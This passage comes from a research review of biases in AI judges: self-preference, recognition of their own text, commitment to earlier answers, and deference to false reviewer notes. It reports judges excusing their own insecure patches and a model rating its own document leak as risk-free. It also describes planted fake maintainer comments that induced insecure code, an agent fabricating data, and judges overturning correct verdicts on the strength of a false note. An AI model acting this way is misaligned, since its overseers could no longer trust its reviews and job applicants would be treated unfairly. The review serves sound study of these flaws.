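The swap is imperfect because two answers can both lose to a third without being equally bad. The judge may also favor its own wrong answer because it makes the same mistake when judging. If it judges C to be the right choice in a multiple-choice question, it should favor any response that picks C, including its own.

Roytburg and colleagues checked whether agreement explained the differences on the tasks with answer keys by using only substitutes that gave the same wrong answer as the judge. The three largest differences that remained were 13 points for Llama-3.3-70B, 12 for Qwen2.5-32B and 8 for Qwen2.5-72B, so agreement does not fully explain them. In another check, they took substitutes only from the two models closest to the judge in overall accuracy. The difference for Qwen2.5-72B was again 8 points, about twice its standard error, but those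 for the other two models were small enough to be due to chance. Leaving out substitutes from the judge's own family barely changed the results.

Having judges reason at length before giving a verdict, a popular remedy for unearned self-preference, may not reliably reduce it. Chen, Wei and colleagues had found that it helped, but when Roytburg and colleagues applied their swap control to judges that reasoned first, the benefit was inconsistent. The difference fell from 23 points to 10 for Llama-3.3-70B on MMLU, but rose from −3 to 18 for Qwen2.5-14B on the mathematics problems.

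### Newer judges

Most of these models are now well behind the best. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models, many of them newer, on pairs of answers of about equal quality. Two other models scored every answer out of 10, and a pair counted as equal if the scores were within 0.25 of each other. The researchers measured how often a judge picked its own answer whichever of the two was shown first. They then subtracted the rate at which it picked a given answer in both orders when other models had written the pair.

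LongCat-Flash-Chat, from the Chinese company Meituan, picked its own answer 74.1 percent of the time against a baseline of 43.4 percent, a bias of about 31 points. At the other extreme, Claude Sonnet 4.5 picked its own answer 19.3 percent of the time against a baseline of 42.2 percent, a bias of about −23 points. Eight models significantly favored themselves and nine significantly favored others. Some of the eight were otherwise good at telling strong answers from weak ones.

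The baseline accounts for indecision, since a judge that cannot choose between its own answer and another will be equally undecided about two answers by other models. It does not account for stylistic preferences, so if LongCat favors a style that it also writes in, the method will count this as self-preference. If the two scoring models overrate Claude's answers, a judge that prefers the alternatives may be right.

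For their medical questions, Ansari and colleagues instead compared the rank each judge gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven judges gave that same answer. All eight judges favored their own answers, by an average of 1.22 positions out of a possible seven. The largest gap was for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which ranked its own answers at about 1.7 on average, while the other judges ranked them at about 4.7. The average gap was smaller, between 0.53 and 0.62 positions, when the models judged simulated conversations with patients.

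Guessing cannot explain most of this self-preference. A judge that ranked eight answers at random would give its own an average rank of 4.5, which is too high for a weak answer and too low for a strong one. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra wrote the two best sets of answers, yet each ranked its own higher than the other judges did. For the two Qwen models, whose answers the other judges ranked near the bottom, some guessing could account for the whole gap between their rankings of their own answers and the other judges' rankings.

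The result also depends on whether a judge ranks or scores answers. On a scale from 0 to 5, GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers about 0.75 points lower than the other judges did, but it ranked them 2.2 positions higher. Its scores alone would suggest a bias against its own answers. Presumably it marked all answers strictly and took even more points off its competitors' answers than off its own.

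Ansari and colleagues do not yet have a full set of doctors' ratings, so the gaps could include cases where the judge was right about its own answer and the others were wrong. Their method also cannot separate self-preference from taste, because a model presumably writes the kind of answer it rates highly. Judges ranked the two answers from their own company's models 1.27 positions higher than outsiders did, although that average includes the judge's own answer. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites earlier evidence that judges favor models that behave like them. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used a task in which writing style could not give an advantage, and self-preference disappeared when the judges did not know whose work they were rating.

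### Screening résumés

Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, measured self-preference in hiring, where it could keep people from getting interviews. They took 2,245 résumés that job seekers had written before language models were widely used. They deleted the opening summary from each and had nine models write replacements based on the rest of the résumé. Each model then compared its own summary with the original and picked the stronger candidate.

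Eight of the nine models favored their own résumé summaries over human-written ones, by margins of 26 to 98 percentage points. A margin of 98 points means the model picked its own summary 99 percent of the time. Since the models may have written better summaries, Xu and colleagues adjusted for length, tone, vocabulary and similarity to the rest of the résumé. Five large models still favored their own summaries by 67 to 82 points. GPT-4o's 82-point margin, the widest of the five, implies a 91 percent chance of picking its own summary over a human one with the same measured features.

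These features capture only part of what makes a summary good, so the researchers also asked people which summaries they preferred. Three models picked their own summaries even where those people preferred the original. This evidence is weak because it rests on only 30 rated pairs, a limitation Xu and colleagues acknowledged in an earlier version of the study.

They also simulated hiring in 24 occupations. In each run, five candidates entered a pool twice, once with their own summary and once with one written by the judge, and the judge chose four of the ten résumés for interview. Résumés with the judge's summary were 23 to 60 percent more likely to make the shortlist, depending on the occupation. The gap was widest in sales and accounting.

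Guessing on hard cases cannot produce margins this wide. But the study did not have GPT-4o choose between a human summary and one by another model, which would show whether authorship matters. The closest evidence is from comparisons between two AI summaries, where self-preference was weak and inconsistent. GPT-4o picked DeepSeek-V3's summary over its own about 70 percent of the time, and still preferred DeepSeek's after the adjustment for measured features. After the same adjustment, DeepSeek-V3 favored its own summaries over GPT-4o's by 12 points, and Llama-3.3-70B showed almost no preference.

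If GPT-4o prefers DeepSeek's summaries to its own, it would probably prefer them to human ones too. So most of the bias against human applicants is probably a preference for how language models write, rather than for GPT-4o's own writing. Applicants who write their own summaries lose out in both cases, but if the preference is general, an employer could not fix the problem by screening with a different model from the one applicants use.

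Xu and colleagues tried two remedies. Telling the judge to ignore whether a person or an AI wrote the summary reduced GPT-4o's margin from 82 points to 61. Taking a majority vote among GPT-4o and two small models reduced it to 30. The small models had shown little self-preference, but they may also have been poor judges. Replacing them with two coin tosses would have reduced the margin to 41 points and diluted GPT-4o's good judgments as much as its bias.

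### What remains to compare with self-interest

A director could make the same swap with the payroll manager by asking the manager to assess another team's project that is equally late. If the manager calls both projects "on track", the problem is poor judgment. Concern about pay or career could explain only the extra optimism the manager shows about their own project.

Most of the self-preference in the models that Roytburg and colleagues tested resembles the manager's poor judgment. Barring models from judging their own answers would therefore prevent fewer errors than the early measurements suggested. On AlpacaEval, it would reduce the rate at which Llama-3.1-8B picks an inferior answer from about 39 percent to 32 percent. Using a judge that is better at the task would prevent more errors.

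The remaining self-preference is large enough to matter in some judges, and it is in the direction that self-interest would predict. But it disappears or reverses when the same model moves to another task, and nine of the 20 models that Yang and colleagues tested were biased against their own work. Managers' distortions also change direction, but they do so when the reward changes, as when Jensen's manufacturer stopped rushing sales and started reporting losses. None of the experiments on AI judges gave a judge more to gain on one task than on another. A preference for answers that resemble the judge's own would explain the pattern at least as well, without assuming any interest in winning.

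## Whether judges recognize their own work, and what authorship cues do

A manager knows which project is their own, but an AI judge usually reads two unsigned answers. It can favor its own answer out of self-interest only if it can recognize it.

Roytburg and colleagues attributed most of the self-preference in earlier studies to judges' uncertainty about hard questions. Researchers have proposed three other causes. A judge may recognize text that it wrote. It may give high marks to any text that reads like its own, whoever wrote it. Or it may respond to a cue, such as a label or the layout of a conversation, that presents the work as its own. These causes can operate together, but they should have different effects. A judge that favors familiar text should also favor other models that write similarly, and a judge that responds to cues should do so even when they are false.

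### Picking out one's own text

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and a small Llama 2 model summarize 2,000 news articles. They showed each model two summaries of the same article, one of them its own, and asked which it had written. GPT-4 was right 73.5 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Llama 2 could distinguish its summaries only from those written by people. Accuracy fell when the models saw one summary at a time, and GPT-4 labeled almost every summary as not its own, including those it had written.

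Ten newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, showed almost no ability to recognize their own writing in a later test. In *Know Thyself?*, Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) asked each model whether it had written each of a series of texts, a tenth of which were its own. The models averaged 82 percent accuracy on texts of about 100 words and 72 percent on texts of about 500, while always answering "no" would have scored 90 percent. When they had to name the author from a list of all ten models, they were right 10 or 11 percent of the time, no better than guessing.

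On the longer texts, 97.7 percent of the models' guesses named a GPT or Claude model, although these two families had written only 40 percent of the texts. In their written reasoning, the models often associated good writing with GPT and Claude. Some models were also reluctant to claim authorship. GPT-5 almost never answered "yes", and once explained that claiming authorship without certainty was a bad idea. Such caution could hide an ability to recognize their own text.

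In *Self-Generated Text Recognition*, St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues (2026) traced the conflicting results to differences in how researchers ask the question. They tested up to 21 models on summaries, conversations, answers to safety questions, and code. Models generally did better when they compared two texts than when they judged one. They also did better when the texts were inside the user's message than when the texts appeared as the model's own earlier replies.

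Much of the apparent recognition came from models claiming whichever text they thought was better. St. Amand and colleagues used ratings from Arena, a site where people vote between models' answers. In the two-text format, a judge's accuracy rose by about 15 percentage points for each 100 points by which its rating exceeded the other author's. Judges were nearly always right against much weaker models, but did worse than chance against stronger ones because they claimed the stronger model's text. Models that often picked their own text as the better one also tended to pick it as their own (*R*² between 0.61 and 0.89, depending on the type of text). A correlation between recognition and self-preference may therefore arise because models claim the texts they already prefer, as a manager might assume that the better of two unsigned reports was their own.

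Quality doesn't explain everything. When St. Amand and colleagues estimated each judge's accuracy against an equally rated model, 21 of 23 judges were above 50 percent, and the result was statistically clear for 17. But equal ratings mean only that people like the two models' answers equally, so the judge may still prefer its own style.

A model's activations, the numbers it computes as it reads, may also contain information about authorship that does not appear in its answers. *LLM Self-Recognition* (2026) reports an experiment on 8,192 news articles in which a classifier using these activations clearly separated the model's own summaries from human ones, even when the summaries were very short. But the classifier may have detected machine writing in general, since the comparison did not include summaries by other models.

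### Training a model to recognize itself

If recognition causes self-preference, improving recognition should increase self-preference. Panickssery and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, or training them further, on summaries of 500 articles. Both models then identified their own summaries more than 90 percent of the time, and their self-preference rose roughly linearly with recognition.

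The researchers found that better writing did not justify the higher marks, since judges on average slightly preferred the summaries that the models had written before training. The researchers also trained models on unrelated tasks, such as picking the longer summary or the one with more vowels. In these models too, a change in recognition went with a similar change in self-preference.

Panickssery and colleagues presented this as evidence for a causal link but acknowledged that it was not proof. Training may instead have made the models less sensitive to the order of the summaries. Before training, GPT-3.5 reversed its preference in 58 percent of pairs when the summaries changed places, and Llama 2 did so in 89 percent. A judge that responds mostly to position will score close to 50 percent on both recognition and self-preference. If training makes it respond to the summaries' content,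 both scores can move away from 50 percent together, even if neither causes the other.

In a more revealing test, St. Amand and colleagues trained GPT-OSS 20B, a small OpenAI model, to identify text by Qwen 3.0 30B as its own. When it then ranked several models' responses to AlpacaEval instructions, it placed Qwen's 1.14 positions higher than before the training. After Qwen was trained to claim text by the larger GPT-OSS 120B, it ranked that model's responses 0.33 positions higher. Training that only made the models more sensitive to style would not have shifted their preferences toward the particular author they had learned to claim.

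Ordinary recognition training had less consistent effects. GPT-OSS 20B ranked its own responses up to 0.76 positions higher after training and Qwen up to 0.45 higher, but Llama 3.1 8B ranked its own responses lower in five of seven versions of the training.

These experiments show that a model's preference can follow the authorship it has been taught, but a simpler habit might produce the same result. A model trained to answer "which did you write?" by picking Qwen's text may keep picking it when asked "which is better?" The effect was largest when the training questions most resembled the judging task, as this explanation would predict. A useful control would train a model to pick Qwen's text as the work of "author A", with no mention of the model itself. If its preference for Qwen rose just as much, the effect would not depend on the model learning to claim the text as its own.

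### A taste for familiar text

A judge could favor its own answers without any information about who wrote them. Language models write by repeatedly assigning probabilities to the possible next tokens, which are words or parts of words, and choosing among them. Perplexity measures how unexpected a given text is to a given model. If the model assigns the *n* tokens of a text the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, then

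perplexity = exp[−(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ)/*n*].

If a model assigns every token in a text a probability of one half, the text has a perplexity of 2 for that model, and if each probability is one tenth, the perplexity is 10. A model mostly generates tokens to which it assigns a high probability, so its own writing tends to have low perplexity for it.

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed that self-preference is a side effect of judges overrating low-perplexity text. They tested eight models using a collection of 33,000 conversations in which people had compared two models' responses. GPT-4 showed the strongest self-preference. It picked its own response in 94.5 percent of the cases where people preferred that response, and in 57.5 percent of the cases where people preferred the other one.

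They then grouped the pairs by the difference in perplexity between the two responses and compared each judge's choices with people's. Four of the six models they could test this way favored low-perplexity responses more than people did, and it made little difference whether the judge or another model had written the response. This is the pattern that a preference based only on familiarity would produce, rather than a preference for one's own work.

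Wataoka and colleagues could not obtain perplexities for GPT-4, the model whose bias most needed explaining, which leaves a large gap in the evidence. They later found that Llama 2 and Llama 3 models also favored familiar, low-perplexity text more than people did, but tested them only on other models' responses. One of the four original models, the 12-billion-parameter oasst-pythia, favored such text but slightly underrated its own responses. GPT-4o's behavior in the résumé experiment is also hard to explain by familiarity alone, since it usually picked DeepSeek-V3's summaries over its own.

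Familiarity may also extend beyond word choice. When a user asked for a list of blue items, GPT-4 began its response by saying that, as a language model, it could not see the user's surroundings. People preferred GPT-3.5's response, which just gave a list, but GPT-4 chose its own. Wataoka and colleagues suggested that GPT-4 judged responses by how well they followed the policies it had learned. A manager who prefers reports written in their own style has a similar bias, and a rival could benefit by copying that style.

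### The same work in a different place

*Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) compared how ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI rate a patch, which is a change to a program, in three arrangements. In the first, the model writes the patch and the user then asks whether it is correct. In the second, the user pastes the patch into a new conversation and asks there. In the third, the model writes and rates the patch in the same reply. Since the patch stays the same, any difference in its rating must come from how the conversation presents it.

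One experiment used SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems with tests that show whether a patch works. Models rated patches for correctness, and the researchers used AUROC to measure how well the ratings separated working patches from failing ones. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen working patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen failing one, with ties counting as half. A perfect judge scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5.

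When GPT-5 rated its own patches in a new conversation, its AUROC was 0.99, meaning it would correctly order about 99 of 100 random pairs of a working and a failing patch. Its AUROC fell to 0.92 when the patch appeared as GPT-5's earlier reply, and to 0.89 when GPT-5 wrote and rated the patch in one reply.

Ratings rose more for failing patches than for working ones, perhaps partly because working patches already had high ratings and little room to rise. But the fall in AUROC shows that the judge also became worse at telling the two apart, so a developer could not fix the problem by subtracting a constant from every rating.

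The bias also affected decisions about safety. Khullar and colleagues planted fake comments from the software's maintainers in program files, instructing models to write insecure code. When a model followed these instructions, they asked whether the resulting patch should be approved. In one setting, the model was five times as likely to approve the patch when the conversation presented it as the model's own. In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the leak of a confidential document at 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a new conversation, but at 0 when it had leaked the document itself. Such extreme reversals were rare, but they were 5 to 10 times as common as reversals in the opposite direction.

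Khullar and colleagues varied how much Claude Sonnet 4 could reason before rating the risk of a patch, and found no consistent change in the bias. In some cases the bias weakened with longer reasoning, which they suggested may make the earlier work look less like the model's own.

When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches, its AUROC stayed at 0.99 even when the conversation presented the patches as Claude's own work. Across pairs of models, the largest shifts in the coding experiments generally occurred when the model had really written the patch it was rating. Presenting a patch as the model's own work therefore had little effect unless the model had written it. Real authorship also had little effect by itself, since GPT-5 scored 0.99 when it rated its own patches in a new conversation.

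*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests a possible explanation. It found that models can tell whether they intended the text in their earlier replies by comparing it with an internal record of what they intended to write. A patch by another model would presumably fail this check. Familiarity could also explain the difference, since another model's patch may be less predictable to the judge. St. Amand and colleagues found that recognition was weaker when text appeared as the model's earlier replies, but Khullar and colleagues found the bias in that same setting. A model's direct answer to "did you write this?" therefore seems a poor guide to whether authorship affects its ratings.

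The pattern is less consistent outside coding. In 200 scenarios involving phishing emails, fake virus warnings and the like, models changed their risk ratings when the actions appeared to be their own, even though researchers had written those actions into the conversation. When an essay on an ethical dilemma appeared to be the judge's own but was not, the average shift in its rating ranged from 0.74 points in the judge's favor for Claude 3.5 Haiku to 2.42 points against it for Gemma 3 27B. Seven of the ten models were harsher on such essays on average.

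Developers can easily miss the problem shown by the coding results. A team that tests its judge on a fixed set of other models' patches would measure an AUROC of 0.99, but might then use the judge to review patches the judge wrote itself, where the AUROC is 0.89. Starting a new conversation for each review avoids most of the problem but takes more computation, because a follow-up question can reuse work already done in the original conversation.

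### Labels on identical work

The coding experiments combined real authorship with a cue. Chae and colleagues separated the two by giving judges work that contained no writing by any model. They gave ten recent models a list of 200 one-sentence constraints for a story, each describing an event, a character, a setting or a style. Each model did the task 30 times, each time choosing the 20 constraints it considered most useful for a single story. The models then rated all 300 sets from 1 to 7 for originality, coherence, how much the parts depended on one another, and whether the story would be worth telling.

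Without labels, seven of the ten judges gave their own sets higher marks on average than other models' sets. The largest gap, 1.09 points, was for Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model, but nearly every other judge also rated Kimi's sets highly. Chae and colleagues therefore estimated the effect of authorship with the model

score = *β*₀ + *β*ₛ × own + judge + author + set,

where "own" is 1 if the judge chose the set and 0 otherwise. The other terms allow for strict or generous judges, for models that choose better sets, and for repeated ratings of the same set.

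With all ten judges, *β*ₛ was 0.18 points. Two judges hardly distinguished between sets, placing at least 81 percent of their ratings on two neighboring scores. Without them, *β*ₛ fell to 0.003. Since dropping judges can bias a result, the researchers also kept all ten and let the effect of authorship differ between them. The average effect was again 0.18, but its 95 percent confidence interval ran from −0.08 to 0.44, so it could plausibly be zero. The group showed no clear self-preference, but individual judges may have favored or penalized their own sets, since the effect had a standard deviation of about 0.4 between judges.

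Chae and colleagues regard this as evidence against familiarity. The models had characteristic tastes: a simple program could correctly identify which model had chosen a set 51 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent by chance. If familiarity mattered, they argue, judges should have favored the sets they would choose themselves. But every set drew on the same 200 sentences, which the judges saw in random order, so a judge's own set would not necessarily have lower perplexity. The wording of ordinary answers may therefore still matter.

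In a second experiment, the researchers paired one of a judge's own sets with another model's set that the judge had rated almost equally. They then showed the judge each set separately, labeled either as "your own selection" or as the work of "another language model". Half the labels were false. Sets labeled as the judge's own scored 0.43 points higher on average, whether or not the label was true, and actual authorship had almost no effect. The gap between labels was 0.57 points for how much the parts depended on one another, 0.53 for originality, 0.32 for whether the story was worth telling, and 0.29 for coherence.

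Most of this gap came from lower marks for work labeled as another model's. On average across the ten judges, the "own" label raised scores by about 0.15 points compared with no label, and the "another language model" label lowered them by about 0.28. But Claude Opus 4.7 raised its scores for work labeled as its own and barely changed them for work labeled as another model's, while GPT-5.5 changed its scores mainly for the latter.

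The effect was weaker when the same ten models judged research proposals, which a separate model had first rewritten in a uniform style. On a scale from 1 to 10, the "own" label raised the overall mark by 0.20 points and the novelty mark by 0.24, but lowered the feasibility mark by 0.12. Simple favoritism would not explain the lower feasibility mark. The label may instead have changed how the judge classified the proposal.

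### Why explicit labels seem to matter only sometimes

Khullar and colleagues also tested explicit labels. In a new conversation, they told the judge that it had written an insecure patch, told it that another model had, or did not mention the author. Each model's average risk ratings usually stayed within 0.5 points across these three conditions, on a 10-point scale. The ratings shifted much more when they presented the patch as the model's earlier reply. They concluded that stating authorship does not reliably cause the bias, which seems to contradict Chae and colleagues.

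Much of the disagreement is about what counts as a small effect. A shift of 0.43 points on a 1-to-7 scale is about 7 percent of the range, and a shift of half a point on a 0-to-10 scale is 5 percent.

| Work | Authors named in the labels | Shift in score | Share of the scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sets of story constraints | The judge or another language model | 0.43 on a 1–7 scale | 7% |
| Research proposals, overall mark | The judge or another language model | 0.20 on a 1–10 scale | 2% |
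| Insecure patches | The judge, another model or nobody | Usually under 0.5 on a 0–10 scale | Under 5% |
| Records of AI agents' actions, rated by Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 | Claude or another company's leading model | Under 0.2 on a 10-point scale | Under 2% |

The last row comes from a similar experiment in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's report on the model's safety tests. Claude models rated how safely an AI agent had behaved, and the prompt attributed the agent's actions either to Claude or to another leading model. All the actions actually came from a weaker Claude model that was not among the judges. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, showed measurable favoritism toward Claude, especially when the prompt reminded it that it was Claude.

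The kind of work probably explains some of the remaining difference. An insecure patch or an agent that gives itself extra permissions has a definite fault. The originality of 20 story constraints is much more a matter of opinion, which leaves more room for a label to influence the mark. The judges also differed between experiments. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to give the same judges both kinds of work, using explicit labels as well as different conversation layouts.

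The effect of authorship labels can vary even within a single experiment. Panickssery and colleagues put true and false authorship labels on summaries from two collections of news articles. On one collection, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 preferred whichever summary was labeled as their own. Swapping the labels made no clear difference for either model on the other collection, or for Llama 2 on either collection.

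A label may have more effect when it contradicts another cue. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (2025) reports that when a model was asked the same question again with its first answer visible, it tended to keep that answer. This tendency largely disappeared when the prompt attributed the first answer to another model of similar size. So a label that barely affects a rating in a new conversation might still weaken the bias toward an earlier answer.

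### Commitment without a material gain

People also judge their own earlier choices leniently. In 1976 the psychologist Barry Staw found that people who were responsible for a failing investment tended to persist with it, which is called commitment bias or escalation of commitment. *Getting out of the Big-Muddy* (2025) lists several explanations, including money already spent, a sense that the project is nearly finished, and feeling personally accountable for the original choice. A related tendency is choice-supportive bias, in which people overrate an option after choosing it and underrate the ones they rejected.

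Accountability can make commitment bias look like ordinary self-interest. Suppose the payroll manager chose the software supplier, and the tests are now going badly. A manager worried about their reputation may defend the supplier because admitting a mistake could cost them a promotion. This manager should become more candid if nobody knows who chose the supplier, or if the director promises not to hold the choice against them. A manager with commitment bias would still overrate the supplier, because making the choice changed their own opinion. In practice the two motives are hard to separate, since people may also want to avoid feeling foolish, which is itself a kind of personal gain.

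The coding experiments resemble commitment bias more than an attempt to protect a reputation. The prompts mentioned no reward for a high rating and no penalty for a bad patch, yet the model was more lenient when it had written the patch earlier in the conversation. When it saw the same patch in a new conversation, it behaved much more like an outside reviewer, whereas a manager with a reputation to protect would still know the patch was theirs.

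Language models may reach this result without anything like human self-justification. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) conjectures that once a model has given an answer, it then produces an explanation that makes the answer look likely, because each new piece of text has to fit what came before. On this account, a favorable rating would follow naturally from a confident patch. This cannot be the whole explanation, since another model's patch in the same position usually had much less effect.

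The difference affects which remedy works. If a manager is protecting a reputation, a director can encourage honesty by rewarding candor. To avoid commitment bias, the director needs a reviewer who had no part in the original decision. For an AI judge, a new conversation with the same model can serve as that reviewer, and it restored GPT-5's AUROC to 0.99. A new conversation would not remove a model's preference for its own style, because that preference is present in every conversation.

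## How framing and stated opinions move a verdict

People who ask an AI judge for a verdict often include opinions about the work, such as an earlier reviewer's note or a remark about what they expect the judge to find. Unlike an authorship label, these opinions convey how good someone thinks the work is, and they can trigger sycophancy.

### How judging differs from conversation

Most research on sycophancy concerns chat assistants, where a user can keep objecting to an answer and the pressure builds up. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) tested 13 models. The rate of agreement with the user rose from 22 percent to 71 percent over conversations in which the user asked directly for the model's view.

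An AI judge usually gives a single verdict on finished work. This makes its sycophancy easier to isolate, because researchers can keep the work the same and change only a cue, such as a sentence stating an opinion.

*Challenging the Evaluator* (Kim and Khashabi, 2025) tested eight models by giving them conflicting answers to multiple-choice questions they had already answered. Each conflicting answer came from another model, with its reasoning, and appeared either as the user's rebuttal or beside the original answer in a new prompt that asked which was more accurate. The models adopted the conflicting answer 56.1 percent of the time when it was a rebuttal and 43.6 percent of the time in the side-by-side comparison. When their original answer was correct, they abandoned it 45 percent of the time after a rebuttal and 31 percent of the time in the side-by-side comparison. Only GPT-4o mini switched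 more often in the side-by-side comparison.

In conversation, a user's tone could matter more than the reasons they gave. The models switched to the user's answer 84.5 percent of the time when the user just wrote "The answer should be C", but only 24.1 percent of the time when a formally worded message presented the same answer, also without reasons, for them to assess.

Asking for a side-by-side judgment therefore seems to reduce sycophancy. But that prompt did not reveal which answer the user preferred, so the experiment cannot show how a judge behaves when a prompt does.

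### False notes to judges that can check the facts

Some developers give AI judges tools to check the work themselves. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, tested whether access to tools protects a judge from a misleading opinion. Four models judged about 980 pieces of work by AI agents: database changes, file sorting, web research, command-line tasks and software repairs. The judges could read the record of the agent's actions and, depending on the task, run code, query databases, open files or search the web. The researchers knew from separate automatic checks whether the agent had succeeded.

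Each judge assessed each piece of work three times, and the majority counted as its verdict. The researchers then repeated the three runs with a sentence added to the judge's instructions, stating that a domain expert had already reviewed the work and confidently reached the opposite verdict.

| Judge | Accuracy without the note | Correct verdicts overturned | Wrong verdicts corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
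| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76% | 287 of 747 (38%) | 150 of 232 (65%) |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 71% | 196 of 691 (28%) | 120 of 289 (42%) |
| Qwen3-235B | 72% | 169 of 707 (24%) | 126 of 273 (46%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75% | 78 of 731 (11%) | 81 of 247 (33%) |

Opus 4.7, the most accurate judge without the note, was also the most easily misled by it. Its accuracy would fall to 47 percent if the note appeared only when Opus was right. Sonnet 4.6 was the hardest to mislead, but self-preference may have helped it resist notes criticizing the software repairs and command-line work, which it had produced. The note overturned as few as 3 percent of correct verdicts, for Sonnet 4.6 on software repairs, and as many as 77 percent, for Qwen on database tasks, where Qwen had only 47 correct verdicts to overturn.

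All four judges abandoned wrong verdicts more readily than correct ones. The evidence therefore still influenced them, unless the cases they got wrong were harder to decide. Some of the changes may also be due to chance. Three more runs without a note would have shown how often the majority verdict changes anyway.

In one case, an agent had copied 200 customer records into a database. Without the note, the judge queried the database, found all 200 records and passed the agent with a stated confidence of 0.99. With the note, it found the same 200 records and wrote that they strongly indicated success, but it failed the agent, explaining, "I defer to the expert's judgment with moderate confidence."

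Brown and colleagues use the term "over-trust" for cases where the judge checks the work, reaches the right conclusion and then overrides it. They attributed 75 percent of Opus 4.7's harmful changes and 67 percent of Sonnet 4.6's to over-trust. These figures come from a panel of three AI models that included Opus 4.7.

The other two judges more often invented a fault or stopped checking too early. In one case of stopping early, an agent was supposed to analyze a database of 300,000 employees but made up 12 rows of data instead. Without a note, the judge used its tools 30 times, found the problem and rated the work 25 percent complete. With a note saying that the work met every requirement, the judge used its tools 11 times and rated the work 95 percent complete.

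The Claude judges' verdicts changed more often when the judges had taken more steps to investigate, but difficult cases probably take longer to check and are also easier to overturn.

### Wording, source and firmness

To find out which features of a note matter, Brown and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.6 failed work and a list of seven or nine possible faults, and asked which ones were present. They measured how many of the remaining faults it marked after reading the note:

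effect = (faults marked with the note − faults marked without it) / (faults on the list − faults marked without it).

If the judge marks two of seven faults without the note and six with it, the effect is 4/5, or 80 percent.

Asserting that the faults were present had a much larger effect than asking the judge to check for them. A plain assertion had an effect of 65 percent, an instruction to treat the faults as established had 46 percent, and notes asking the judge to verify them had 22 to 24 percent, depending on the phrasing.

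The effect also depended on the note's stated source. It was 80 percent for a domain expert, 69 percent for a reviewer, 62 percent when no source was named, 54 percent for an automated checker and 38 percent for an earlier AI judge. Attributing a claim to a machine therefore made it less persuasive than leaving it unattributed.

Firmer claims had larger effects too. The effect was 62 percent when the note described the faults as definitely present, 41 percent for "likely", 35 percent for "appearing" and 22 percent for "possibly".

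These results come from a single judge. The individual faults also had no answer key, so some of the extra faults the judge marked may have been real.

Even a casual remark can change a verdict. Brown and colleagues tested a note whose writer admitted to only skimming the work but thought the agent might not have finished. It overturned an average of 11 percent of correct verdicts across the combinations of judge and dataset, compared with 31 percent for the confident expert's note. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) investigates whether an earlier score has a similar effect.

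### Condemning good work and approving bad work

A false note can lead a judge to fail good work or pass bad work. Brown and colleagues found that, on four of the five datasets, it was easier to make a judge fail good work than pass bad work.

| Task | Good work wrongly failed | Bad work wrongly passed |
|---|---|---|
| Database changes | 61% | 34% |
| Web research | 53% | 14% |
| File sorting | 50% | 18% |
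| Command-line tasks | 28% | 5% |
| Software repairs | 21% | 36% |

Each percentage is the share of the judges' correct verdicts that the note overturned. All four judges were easier to push toward condemnation when the software repairs were excluded. Including the repairs made the pattern mixed, because they were about half of the sample.

The task itself may explain much of this, because an agent passes only if it meets every requirement, so a judge needs just one doubtful point to justify failing it. For example, an agent that had to identify instruments in the Metropolitan Museum of Art called one a "huqin". The museum calls it an "erhu", which is a type of huqin. Without the note, the judge treated this as a minor inaccuracy and passed the agent. With the note, it failed the agent for the same discrepancy, which it treated as a wrong identification.

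Excusing bad work can be harder, because the judge may have to explain away a missing file or a wrong number. Software repairs may be different because the agents often wrote tests that their repairs passed, which gave the judge a reason to believe a claim of success. Brown and colleagues also suspect that the judges had seen some of these widely used problems during training.

### Labels that judges rarely mention

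A cue can also influence a verdict without giving an opinion of the work. Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025), in *The Silent Judge*, had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash compare 100 pairs of explanations from the internet forum Reddit and 100 pairs of short stories. Invented labels attributed each text to a human, a human expert, a language model or an unknown source. The researchers then swapped the labels within each pair and calculated

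shift = share of first texts chosen with labels A and B − share chosen with labels B and A.

When GPT-4o compared explanations, for example, it chose the first one 62 percent of the time when the first was labeled "expert" and the second "unknown", and 44 percent of the time when the labels were swapped. This is a shift of 18 percentage points toward the expert. The table shows the shifts for the other labels, in percentage points.

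| Judge | Texts | Human over unknown | Human over AI | AI over unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Explanations | 7 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | Stories | 14 | 16 | 4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Explanations | 3 | 6 | 5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Stories | 6 | 22 | 5 |

The full ranking of source labels is expert, human, AI, unknown. The lower part is fairly well supported, since every comparison points the same way, although the smallest shifts are only a few verdicts. The expert's place at the top is less certain because it depends on GPT-4o's judgments of explanations, where the expert label added 18 points compared with an unknown source and the human label added only 7.

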